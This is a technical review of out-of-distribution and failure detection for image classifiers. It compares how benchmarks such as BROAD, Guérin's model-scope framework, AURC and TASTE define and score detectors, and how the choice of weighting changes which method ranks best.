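Karunanayake and colleagues favour a single defence against adversarial and OOD inputs because it is simpler to build, secure and maintain. Such a defence can either classify altered familiar images correctly and reject foreign ones, or reject both. They note that some earlier methods that reject both needed different settings for adversarial and OOD inputs, which reduces that simplicity.

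An insurer looking for forged photographs would want the rejection even when the classifier is right.

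## Should a detector look for the model's own errors instead?

A user who only needs correct answers has no reason to reject an altered photograph that the classifier still labels correctly. Guérin and colleagues apply this reasoning to every kind of input. They propose that developers judge a detector by whether it rejects the images that the deployed model gets wrong, rather than by whether it rejects new, shifted or adversarial ones. They argue that this was always the aim, and that researchers used OOD detection as a proxy because they assumed that a model handles correctly whatever its training data contain.

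### The scope of a model

Let $\Omega(x)$ be the correct answer for an image $x$ and $f(x)$ the model's answer. The *model scope* is the set of images that the model gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect detector, or *monitor*, accepts exactly these images:

$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_f \\ 1 \text{ (reject)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

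Guérin and colleagues call the task of imitating this monitor *out-of-model-scope detection*, though most other researchers call it failure detection. A perfect OOD detector follows the same rule with $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$, the set of in-distribution images, in place of $\mathcal{D}_f$. The same scores can be used for both tasks, which differ only in which images a detector should reject.

The two sets differ in two regions:

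- Some images are OOD but the model handles them correctly, like a brightened cat that it still labels "cat". Rejecting them makes the system less available without making it safer.
- Some images are in-distribution but the model gets them wrong, like an ordinary photograph of a frog that it labels "ship". Accepting them lets errors through.

With new classes the first region is empty, because none of the labels the model can give is right. The second region remains.

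The perfect monitor is a very demanding target. If a classifier has two classes and no input belongs to a third, switching the label at every rejection by a perfect monitor would produce a perfect classifier. The definition also puts lucky guesses in scope, so the perfect monitor would accept a prediction about a lesion hidden under ink if the label happened to be right, whereas Anthony and colleagues would still reject it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), an aviation framework, defines the scope more loosely, as the inputs on which a model is "acceptably accurate".

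### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection stands in for error detection. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID datasets and paired each with nine OOD datasets, which makes 27 in total:

- three collections of new classes
- three changes of appearance (brightness, blur and pixelation)
- three adversarial attacks (FGSM, DeepFool and PGD)

With two network architectures, this gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a detector that never confuses ID with OOD and count how many of the model's errors it caught.

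Even for new classes, the ideal detector's median recall, the share of the model's errors it caught, was below 0.93, so it typically missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower for changed appearance and for attacks. Precision, the share of rejected images that the model had got wrong, was always 1 for new classes but considerably lower for the other two groups.

Simple arithmetic explains the pattern. If a test has $n_{\text{id}}$ ID images with error rate $e_{\text{id}}$, and $n_{\text{ood}}$ OOD images with error rate $e_{\text{ood}}$, the perfect OOD detector has

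$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_{\text{ood}}\, e_{\text{ood}}}{n_{\text{ood}}\, e_{\text{ood}} + n_{\text{id}}\, e_{\text{id}}}, \qquad \text{precision} = e_{\text{ood}}$$

The table applies this to the ResNet-34 from the brightness example, which misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The figures assume equal numbers of ID and OOD images.

| OOD images | Model's error rate on them | Recall of errors | Precision |
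|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 100% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Brightness factor 4 | 62% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Brightness factor 3 | 45% | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Brightness factor 2 | 20% | 0.76 | 0.20 |

Testing on equal numbers of ordinary photographs and new-class images makes the detector look more useful than it would be where new classes are rare. If only 1% of the inputs show new classes, the same model makes about 624 errors on ordinary photographs for every 100 on new classes, and the perfect OOD detector catches just 14% of all the errors.

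Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis, MSP, energy, MSP with ReAct, energy with ReAct, and Outside-the-Box, which encloses the features of the training images in boxes and rejects anything outside them. The results differed between the two tasks. For example, Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall at detecting errors, but not at detecting OOD images. They picked the best threshold for each test using the correct answers, so a deployed monitor would probably do worse.

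If a monitor is meant to catch the model's errors, it makes little sense to teach it that misclassified training images are normal. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes used by the Outside-the-Box monitor. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out, the monitor's average recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small but consistent across the scenarios.

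### Where the proposals draw the line

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, reached a similar proposal from the dispute over whether to accept or reject sensory changes. They make the answer depend on the model:

| Input | New-class detection | Full-spectrum evaluation | Rejecting every shift | Model-specific detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image, right label | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
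| Ordinary image, wrong label | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Shifted image, right label | Not in the test | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Shifted image, wrong label | Not in the test | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| New class | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

They point out that the middle two columns are special cases of the last. Full-spectrum evaluation is right for a model that labels every ordinary and shifted image correctly, while rejecting every shift is right for a model that labels all ordinary images correctly and all shifted ones incorrectly.

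Real models fall in between, and their accuracy varies widely. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 36% of the renditions in ImageNet-R correctly, a ResNet-50 pre-trained with CLIP 61%, and a large CLIP transformer 88%. On the deliberately difficult ImageNet-A, the ordinary ResNet-50 gets nothing right and the large transformer gets 71% right. A detector should therefore reject all of ImageNet-A when used with the ordinary ResNet-50, but only 29% of it when used with the large transformer.

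Averly and Chao also report that the more accurate a model is on shifted images, the easier it is to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Some of this effect comes from their measure, the F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of accepting correct answers. Even though a detector that accepts every answer doesn't separate right from wrong, on ImageNet-R it would have an F1 score of 0.53 with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.93 with the large transformer.

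### Softmax confidence is hard to beat

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran the broadest of the early comparisons. They too say a detector should reject an image if the classifier labels it wrongly. They object that in most OOD papers the stated goal is to catch a classifier's failures, but the experiments test whether a method can spot "outliers", which are defined without reference to the classifier.

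Their measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC):

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\, dc$$

Here $c$ is the share of images that the system accepts, starting with those it is most confident about, and $r(c)$ is the error rate among them. Suppose a system ranks four images by confidence and mislabels only the third. The error rates after one, two, three and four images are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average about 0.15. If the mislabeled image came last, the average would be about 0.06, and a lower average is better.

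Jaeger and colleagues used six datasets, including camera-trap photographs and tissue slides. They added image corruptions, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. The table shows some of their results for a vision transformer, with AURC as a percentage.

| Classifier's task and test | Softmax confidence (MSP) | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap animals, ordinary test | 8.6 | 18.8 |
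| Camera-trap animals, with new classes | 26.7 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as new classes | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 5.3 | 4.9 |

None of the methods taken from the literature beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests. Softmax confidence was best or close to best on every ordinary test and every shift except new classes. Methods designed for OOD detection did best mainly when the new classes came from a very different context, such as when a house-number classifier receives photographs of animals.

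Jaeger and colleagues found that many papers had also accidentally made the baseline perform worse. Computers round softmax probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions get tied scores. With a transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of images at the usual 32-bit precision. With 64-bit precision, the AUROC for telling right from wrong answers rose from 0.86 to 0.95.

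Results on medical images are similar. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, from retina photographs to breast ultrasound. None consistently beat the softmax baseline at catching errors on ordinary scans, including scores with a good record in OOD detection. Averly and Chao also found that MSP was generally the best of five detectors at catching misclassified images, whether ordinary or shifted, but that no detector was clearly best on new classes.

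These groups disagree about which measure to use. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid AURC because a more accurate classifier has a lower AURC even if its confidence scores are no better at finding errors. Jaeger and colleagues want accuracy to count. A method that changes the classifier also changes which images it gets wrong, so it could raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. On CIFAR-100, for example, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than averaging 50 predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. But the averaging prevented some errors and had a better AURC (6.7% against 7.3%, where lower is better). AURC is better for choosing a whole system, and AUROC is better for choosing a score to add to a fixed classifier.

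Work from late 2026 weakens the claim that nothing beats softmax confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, observe that MSP hardly changes when an image's features move in a direction that leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged. Their score, CANARY, measures whether the part of the features that MSP misses is typical of the predicted class. Across five networks, it matched or improved on MSP in 382 of 385 comparisons under shift. The gains were largest on datasets where MSP did poorly, such as ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

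Combining a feature distance with confidence can make error detection worse, as it did for a ten-class classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026). The classifier most often erred by confusing cats and dogs. Such images may well lie close to training images of the wrong class, in which case the distance would not help detect the error.

### Why the two tasks rank methods differently

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky scored their nine detectors on new-class detection and on failure detection, which requires rejecting misclassified ImageNet photographs as well as new classes. The table compares five of the detectors.

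| Detector | ImageNet-OOD, new classes | ImageNet-OOD, failures | OpenImage-O, new classes | OpenImage-O, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.869 | 0.846 | 0.900 |
| Max-Logit | 0.805 | 0.841 | 0.879 | 0.892 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.807 | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.885 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| ASH-B | 0.795 | 0.810 | 0.901 | 0.883 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP at finding new classes but trails it by 1.7 points at finding failures. On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit leads MSP by 0.7 points on the first task and trails it by 2.8 on the second. This looks odd, since both tasks require rejecting the same new-class images.

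The explanation lies in the ID images. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of them, the AUROC for new classes is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{new}} = a\, A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\, A_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first term compares new classes with ID images that the classifier gets right, and the second compares them with those it gets wrong. If $a$ is 0.76 and MSP has $A_{\text{right}} = 0.88$ and $A_{\text{wrong}} = 0.54$, its overall AUROC is 0.798. A rival with 0.87 and 0.60 reaches 0.805. The rival is slightly worse at separating new classes from correctly labelled images, but it has a higher overall AUROC because it scores the classifier's mistakes as more normal.

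These component figures are invented, but Max-Logit's actual lead over MSP also comes from accepting more misclassified ID images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that it was no better than MSP at keeping correctly classified images. They conclude that recent detectors improved on earlier benchmarks by ignoring misclassified ID images rather than by detecting OOD images better.

For someone looking for new species, accepting a misidentified robin is correct, because a robin isn't new. But many papers present gains on this task as progress in catching a model's failures. When Jaeger and colleagues test new classes, they remove misclassified ID images, so accepting them doesn't affect a method's score. Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly labelled ID images instead of 95% of all ID images, which allows a stricter threshold. All five of their detectors then missed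 fewer new-class images, and MSP, which improved the most, matched the more elaborate methods.

### Does the shift matter to the model?

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, try to keep the idea of distribution shift but count only the part that affects the model. Their score combines the model's output $f$, such as the probability of its predicted class, with an estimate of the training density $p$:

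$$T(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla \log p(x) + \Delta f(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the changes to the image that would alter the output most. The gradient $\nabla \log p$ points towards more typical images, and $\Delta f$ measures how sharply the output curves. Averaged over the training distribution, the score is zero. Averaged over a test distribution $q$, it becomes

$$-\int q(x)\, \big[\nabla \log q(x) - \nabla \log p(x)\big] \cdot \nabla f(x)\; dx$$

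The difference in brackets describes how the distribution has shifted. If the shift is at right angles to every direction that changes the output, the product is zero, no matter how large the shift is.

Their first experiment shows this in two dimensions. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the model has to predict $x_2 - x_1$, and the test inputs are shifted 10 units in some direction. For a model that computes $x_2 - x_1$ exactly, the score is $x_1 - x_2$. Shifting the inputs along the diagonal $(1,1)$ leaves the average score at zero, while shifting them along $(1,-1)$ raises it to about 14. A density score changes by the same amount on average in both cases, because both shifts are equally far from the centre.

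But the exact model would be right after either move. The score measures how far a shift moves the output, and the new output can also be correct. Kozyra and Reinert used a small trained network, which did make its largest errors when the inputs moved in the sensitive direction. TASTE tracks errors when the model extrapolates badly, as networks often do, but its formula doesn't use the correct answer.

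With handwritten digits, the score closely tracked the classifier's errors. Sliding the digits across a larger blank frame changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the score. Rotating them lowered accuracy, and the score rose as accuracy fell. Density scores could not distinguish the harmless sliding from the harmful rotation.

The benchmark results are more mixed. On ImageNet, Kozyra and Reinert used a variant that leaves out the curvature term and combines responses from many classes.

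| ID dataset and test | TASTE's AUROC | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attacks | 0.614 | 0.598 (ReAct) |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.619 | 0.626 (energy) |
| CIFAR-10, other datasets | 0.765 | 0.852 (energy) |
| CIFAR-10, overall | 0.630 | 0.608 (ViM) |
| ImageNet, attacks | 0.774 | 0.787 (SCOPED) |
| ImageNet, other datasets | 0.849 | 0.943 (ViM) |
| ImageNet, overall | 0.799 | 0.761 (Mahalanobis) |

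TASTE has the best overall figure both times, but it is well behind on the "other datasets", where new classes are the usual target. On ImageNet, attacks make up about two thirds of the overall average. If the two groups are weighted equally, TASTE's lead over Mahalanobis shrinks from nearly 4 points to less than 1. These tests also reward a detector for separating whole datasets. A task-aware score like TASTE is designed to accept a corrupted photograph that the classifier still labels correctly, but the benchmark can penalize it for doing so.

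On ImageNet, TASTE takes about 20 times as long per image as MSP. It also depends on a good estimate of the training density, and Kozyra and Reinert offer no simple way to check whether an estimate is good enough.

### Purposes that error detection doesn't serve

Failure detection is very well suited to avoiding action on wrong answers. Other purposes require a detector to flag inputs that the model gets right, or to distinguish between alarms that a perfect error monitor would treat alike.

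Suppose a survey collects 10,000 wildlife photographs, 20 of which show a new species, and the classifier mislabels 6% of the rest. A perfect error detector would reject all 20 and about 600 photographs of familiar animals. An expert looking for the new species would find it in only about one of every 31 rejected photographs. Li and colleagues make the related objection that uncertainty and newness are different properties. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky take failure detection seriously, but still consider new-class detection relevant for systems that collect unfamiliar examples and learn from them.

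A security team would want a record of failed attacks. If an attacker alters a stop sign and the classifier still reads it correctly, a perfect error monitor accepts the image, so the team doesn't learn about the attacker until an attack succeeds. The monitor also doesn't help someone separate computer-generated pictures from real ones if the classifier labels the generated ones correctly, such as by labeling a generated dog "dog".

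Retraining creates another difficulty, because the new model $f'$ has a different scope and the monitor may need to accept images that it should have rejected before. Developers have to run the new model on labelled images to determine again which ones count as errors. By contrast, the definition of a new species changes only if the list of known classes does.

The contrast is smaller in practice, because retraining can also affect how well a new-class detector works. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, each trained on ImageNet by a different method. No detector was best for all of them. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. A developer who retrains a model should therefore retest its detector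 for either task, but in failure detection, retraining also changes which inputs the detector should reject.

Guérin's group can define an error without listing threats, but developers still need to consider which threats they expect in order to set a good threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), a study from the same group, compared ways of setting a monitor's threshold when the target is errors. The best thresholds came from ordinary images combined with examples of the threat that the monitor would later face. Adding a pool of other threats was no substitute. Comparing the best version of each approach, the researchers found that ordinary images alone did better than this mix by one measure and equally well by another.

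### Two scores instead of one

A system can also check separately whether an image is OOD and whether the classifier is likely to be wrong about it. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives each image an OOD score and a confidence score, each with its own threshold, and accepts the image only if it passes both. To illustrate why both matter, the paper compares two classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, one on ordinary images and the other on images with patches pasted in from other images (CutMix). The CutMix classifier was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, while the ordinary one was better at ranking its errors below its correct predictions by confidence. Neither result alone shows which classifier to deploy, but the ordinary one did better on a measure that combines the two tasks.

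The second score helped considerably with OOD images that look very different from the training data, but only slightly with similar ones. The evaluation also favors adding the second score, because one of its measures takes the best result over all pairs of thresholds on the test data. One of these pairs switches the OOD score off, so adding that score can never make this measure worse, though it could worsen results for a developer who has to fix both thresholds in advance.

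Li, Sha and colleagues treat both kinds of rejected images alike, as images the system should not classify. A wildlife survey could handle them differently, sending images with high OOD scores to a taxonomist and low-confidence images of familiar animals to a volunteer. Even a perfect error monitor could not sort the images this way, because it only outputs accept or reject.

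## Which methods count as successes under a broad definition?

A wildlife survey can use a detector that looks only for new species, but many systems must handle a wider range of unusual inputs. A public image service may receive blurred photographs, computer-generated pictures, tampered files and objects missing from its label list. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) argue in *Expecting The Unexpected* that a detector should catch all of these, because any of them can cause trouble. They call this *broad OOD detection*. They say that most research concentrates on new classes, so the resulting detectors catch only the kinds of unusual input their designers anticipated.

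One example is CSI, a detector that multiplies its score by the length of an image's feature vector. This helps it detect new classes, which tend to produce short vectors. An attacked image may instead produce an unusually long vector, and multiplying by its length could then make the attack harder to detect.

Classifying a blurred or noisy image correctly is often better than raising an alarm, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues accept. But raising an alarm can be easier, and adding a detector to a finished classifier doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. Some images also have no single right answer. If a system that screens for dangerous objects receives a picture of a knife and a hat, it could correctly answer "hat" and still miss the knife.

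### Twelve datasets in five types

Their benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet as the ID dataset and has twelve OOD datasets. The last column shows how often a vision transformer, one of the two classifiers they tested, labels the images correctly.

| Type | OOD images | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O | None |
| Adversarial attacks | PGD and AutoAttack | 0.5% to 77% |
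| Synthetic images | Pictures of ImageNet classes from two generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion | 86% and 56% |
| Corruptions | Blur, noise, snow and brightness, all at the highest severity | 42% to 76% |
| Several labels | 2,000 photographs that each show at least two ImageNet classes | Undefined |

Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran each attack once against each classifier, the transformer and a ResNet-50. They built the several-labels dataset from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. To check that detectors weren't just responding to COCO's style, they made a second set with only one ImageNet class per photograph. With the transformer, MSP had an AUROC of 0.72 on the first set and 0.53 on the second, so it was responding mostly to the extra object.

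BROAD has two scoring modes. In *distribution shift detection*, the detector should reject every shifted image, whatever the classifier's answer. In *error detection*, it should separate shifted images that the classifier gets wrong from ordinary images that it gets right. Error detection leaves out images from new classes and images with several labels, because no answer is correct for them. It also leaves out synthetic images, because Guille-Escuret and colleagues saw no clear motivation for including them.

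They found the relative performance of methods remarkably consistent between the two modes and suggested that designers may not have to choose between them. Some of their results suggest otherwise. On the brightened photographs, 56% of which the ResNet-50 labels correctly, energy is better than MSP at detecting the shift (0.758 against 0.703) but worse at detecting the errors (0.909 against 0.928).

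### Combining the specialists

Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested 17 single scores and found that each did poorly on at least one type. They therefore combined several scores. For each image, their ensemble collects the values of existing scores in a list $s$, then estimates how common that combination is among ordinary images:

$$p(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

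The detector uses a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of ten normal distributions, fitted to the scores of held-out ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. It rejects images whose combination of scores has a low density under this mixture.

The mixture can flag an unusual combination of scores even when each score is typical on its own. Suppose two scores each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. If both scores are 1.5, their squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is only about 2.4. Scores of 1.5 and −1.5 are individually just as common, but their squared distance is 45 because the two scores almost never differ this much.

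With the transformer, the best ensemble has an average AUROC of 0.844 over the five types, compared with 0.776 for the best single score. The ensemble's average is higher because it avoids bad results, not because it beats the scores that do best on particular types. Choosing the best single score for each type would give an average of 0.858, but a deployed system could do this only if the type of each image were known.

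The gain is smaller with the ResNet-50. The ensemble averages 0.739, which is 1.9 points higher than the 0.719 for SHE, a score that compares an image's features with stored patterns for each class. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report an improvement of 4.04 points, which is the lead over ReAct, although their table also includes SHE.

They argue that modelling the whole distribution avoids the bias of designing a score for one kind of shift. It reduces that bias, but someone still has to choose the scores, and which inputs have low density depends on the coordinates, as it does with images. They did choose the scores using only ID data, avoiding highly correlated pairs and preferring scores that detected the classifier's ordinary errors well. The full ensemble takes 11.5 times as long as classification alone. A faster version with five scores adds only 25% to the classification time and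 averages 0.827.

### How the weights choose the winner

The five-type average weights each type equally. The table shows how much this weighting matters for two versions of the Mahalanobis detector, one that averages distances over all the transformer's layers and one that uses only the last layer. The last two averages are calculated from the published figures.

| Type | Mahalanobis, all layers | Mahalanobis, last layer | Ensemble |
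|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 0.892 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| Adversarial attacks | 0.856 | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| Synthetic images | 0.725 | 0.690 | 0.785 |
| Corruptions | 0.956 | 0.833 | 0.928 |
| Several labels | 0.261 | 0.634 | 0.733 |
| **Average over five types** | 0.738 | 0.776 | 0.844 |
| **Average without several labels** | 0.857 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| **Average over twelve datasets** | 0.827 | 0.813 | 0.876 |

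The all-layer detector ranks behind nine other single scores on the published average. If that average leaves out the several-labels type, the detector becomes the best single score, and the ensemble's lead over the best single score shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.5. The detector is also the best single score if each of the twelve datasets counts equally, because corruptions then have four times the weight of the several-labels type.

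The point at which the order changes is easy to calculate. Let $w$ be the weight of the several-labels type, and divide the remaining weight equally among the other four. The all-layer detector beats the last-layer one when

$$0.857(1-w) + 0.261w > 0.811(1-w) + 0.634w$$

which is true when $w$ is below about 11%. A service that seldom receives pictures of several known objects should prefer the all-layer detector, and one that often receives them should not. The detectors and images are the same in both cases.

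Reweighting doesn't always change which single score is best. With the ResNet-50, SHE ranks first whether or not the several-labels type counts, but leaving that type out moves the all-layer Mahalanobis detector from fourteenth place to second.

### The same blurred photograph under two definitions

BROAD's main scoring mode counts rejecting a blurred photograph of a dog as a success, while full-spectrum evaluation counts it as a false alarm. The table scores three invented detectors that rank ordinary photographs of known classes, blurred photographs of known classes, and photographs of new classes. The broad score gives equal weight to detecting blur and detecting new classes. The full-spectrum score treats ordinary and blurred photographs, in equal numbers, as in-distribution.

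| Ranking, from least to most suspicious | Broad AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, new classes, blurred | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary and blurred mixed, new classes | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary, blurred, new classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first detector is perfect under one definition but no better than guessing under the other. The second detects new classes perfectly but does not respond to blur, so it loses a quarter of its score under the broad definition.

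The third detector satisfies both definitions, but only because AUROC doesn't require a threshold. A deployed detector must set one either below the blurred photographs' scores, which rejects them, or above, which accepts them. Either choice is wrong for every blurred photograph under one of the two definitions.

Researchers already label the same images in opposite ways. Karmacharya and colleagues count the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R as OOD, so their detector should reject them. Adaloglou and colleagues count both as in-distribution. A change that improves a detector's results on one test could therefore make them worse on the other.

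A broad definition also changes what counts as a shortcut. A program that measured only graininess might do very well on BROAD's noise dataset, and that would be a legitimate success because noisy images are among the benchmark's targets. In a test of new classes, the same program would be exploiting an irrelevant difference between datasets.

### Failures inside an average

The average over types can also hide a serious failure on one dataset. BROAD's published results for individual datasets include several examples:

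| Detector and classifier | Type average | Results for individual datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, ResNet-50 | New classes, 0.67 | 0.88, 0.85 and 0.29 |
| Ensemble, ResNet-50 | Synthetic images, 0.62 | 0.77 and 0.48 |
| Energy, transformer | Adversarial attacks, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.25 |

The ensemble scores 0.48 on BigGAN images, which the ResNet-50 labels correctly 89% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary photographs. In most pairs of one generated and one real image, 12 of the 17 single scores rate the generated image as more normal. This is a failure if the detector is meant to find fakes, but not if the user only needs correct labels.

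Energy scores 0.25 on the PGD attack aimed at the transformer, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to under 1%. An attacker with access to the transformer would choose that attack over the three that energy detects better, so the average of 0.60 is a poor measure of security. BROAD's attacks also target only the classifier, unlike the adaptive attacks that defeated TriScore.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge that attacks aimed at a detector usually evade it. They argue that a detector is still useful because it forces attackers to design such attacks, whereas images that fool one classifier often fool another without extra work. This is a real benefit, but AUROC against fixed attacks doesn't measure how much extra work an attacker would need.

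### Do unstable rankings call for broader tests?

Detector rankings can change even when every test involves new classes. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They used the same network architecture, standardized the training, and didn't tune the detectors on OOD images. They found that no detector performed best on every pair.

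The amount of training data also mattered. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with the full training sets, but on only 3 with a tenth of the data. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples. Even after the detectors were tuned on OOD images, Mahalanobis's wins fell from 11 pairs with all the data to 6 with a tenth of it.

Two artificial datasets show that such reversals don't depend on details of implementation. Each has two known classes in two dimensions, which both a linear classifier and a nearest-example classifier separate perfectly:

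- In one dataset, the OOD points lie far from both classes and from the boundary between them. The linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from the boundary, so MSP has an AUROC of 0. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training example has an AUROC of 1.
- In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few unusual training examples. MSP now has an AUROC of 1 because the classifier is uncertain about the OOD points. The distance detector manages only 0.325 because the unusual training examples make those points look familiar.

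Tajwar and colleagues concluded that the OOD problem is too broad and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which methods perform consistently. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found similar inconsistency but called for broader tests. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a broad test is good for finding where a detector fails, but its average is a poor basis for choosing a detector for one particular job. Separate results for each type of input are useful for both purposes.

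### Broad tests from 2025 and 2026

Detector rankings are still unstable with newer models. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on vision-language models such as CLIP, which need only the names of the known classes. They used 17 ID datasets, including birds, satellite images and line drawings. With CLIP and a false-alarm rate of 5%, every detector missed at least 89% of OOD images on its worst ID dataset. The best detector changed in 7 of 13 comparisons when they switched between three vision-language models.

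They trace many of the reversals to two quantities. *Level* is how well an image matches its best class name, and *sharpness* is how far that match stands out from the average match. MCM, like MSP, uses softmax, so it reflects only sharpness. On bird photographs, level separated ID from OOD images almost perfectly. The highest-logit score, which uses level, missed 2% of the OOD images, while MCM missed 23%. On ImageNet, sharpness was more useful and MCM did better.

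Outside information can help a detector on one dataset and harm it on another. NegLabel compares an image with words from WordNet that don't describe the known classes. Its miss rate was 13.1 percentage points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38.4 points higher on handwritten digits. The words it chose for other datasets overlapped by about 90% with those it chose for ImageNet, so it had hardly adapted to the digits.

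De la Jara and colleagues propose a wrapper that converts a detector's own score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among ordinary images:

$$G(x) = \min\{U_{\text{detector}}(x),\; U_{\text{level}}(x),\; U_{\text{sharpness}}(x)\}$$

Each $U$ is low when an image looks unusual by that measure, and the detector rejects the image when the lowest of the three falls below a threshold. Because the detector uses the lowest value rather than an average, a normal level can't compensate for an abnormal sharpness. The wrapper considerably reduced MCM's average miss rate, from 42.6% to 30.5%, but that is still high.

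The reversals may be partly predictable. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared detectors across convolutional networks and vision transformers, using groups of statistically tied winners instead of a single average. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding misclassified images with both kinds of network. The best detectors for images from new datasets depended on the network and on how far the images were from the training data.

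They also predicted a shortlist of good detectors from eight measurements of how tightly a network clusters its training images and how well the clusters line up with its classifier. The method was trained on one convolutional architecture and worked on another without using any OOD images for the second. The average shortfall from the best possible choice was 55% to 80% smaller with the shortlist than with the strongest fixed detector. But this comparison favours the shortlist because it uses whichever detector on the list turns out to be best, and a developer without OOD images would have to pick one without knowing which that is.

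Benchmark weights also affect results in newer tests. In Kozyra and Reinert's ImageNet results, Mahalanobis would overtake their method if the standard OOD datasets had more than about 55% of the weight instead of a third. Energy has an AUROC of 0.90 on the standard datasets and 0.22 on the attacks, so its overall AUROC of 0.45 doesn't reflect its performance on either.

### When every category should be rejected

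Some deployers want to reject every category. An archive that accepts only clear, unaltered photographs of known objects would want to reject a blurred or generated picture even if the classifier labels it correctly. BROAD's labels are right for such an archive, and a sensible aim is a minimum level of detection for every category rather than the highest average.

The table compares the averages with the worst results. "Worst test set" counts each combination of attack and target network separately.

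| Detector and classifier | Average over types | Worst type | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, transformer | 0.844 | 0.733 | 0.713 |
| Mahalanobis (last layer), transformer | 0.776 | 0.634 | 0.536 |
| GradNorm, transformer | 0.766 | 0.652 | 0.350 |
| SHE, transformer | 0.747 | 0.609 | 0.573 |
| Ensemble, ResNet-50 | 0.739 | 0.608 | 0.477 |
| SHE, ResNet-50 | 0.719 | 0.609 | 0.523 |

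With the transformer, the ensemble's floor is better evidence for it than its average, since no single score has a floor nearly as high. With the ResNet-50, the ensemble has the better average, but SHE has the higher floor. An archive using that classifier should prefer SHE if performance on the worst category matters most, although neither floor is high enough to be reassuring.

A floor is less useful when different categories need different responses. Jaziri and colleagues point out that a developer might want to clean a noisy image, discard an irrelevant one and retrain the classifier on a new class. A single score can't reliably tell these cases apart, because different images can have the same score. Their method compares an image with cleaned-up versions of itself at several noise levels, using several measures of difference. With ImageNet as ID, a small classifier trained to name the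 source of OOD images was 62% accurate with these measurements and 34% accurate with ten standard detector scores combined.

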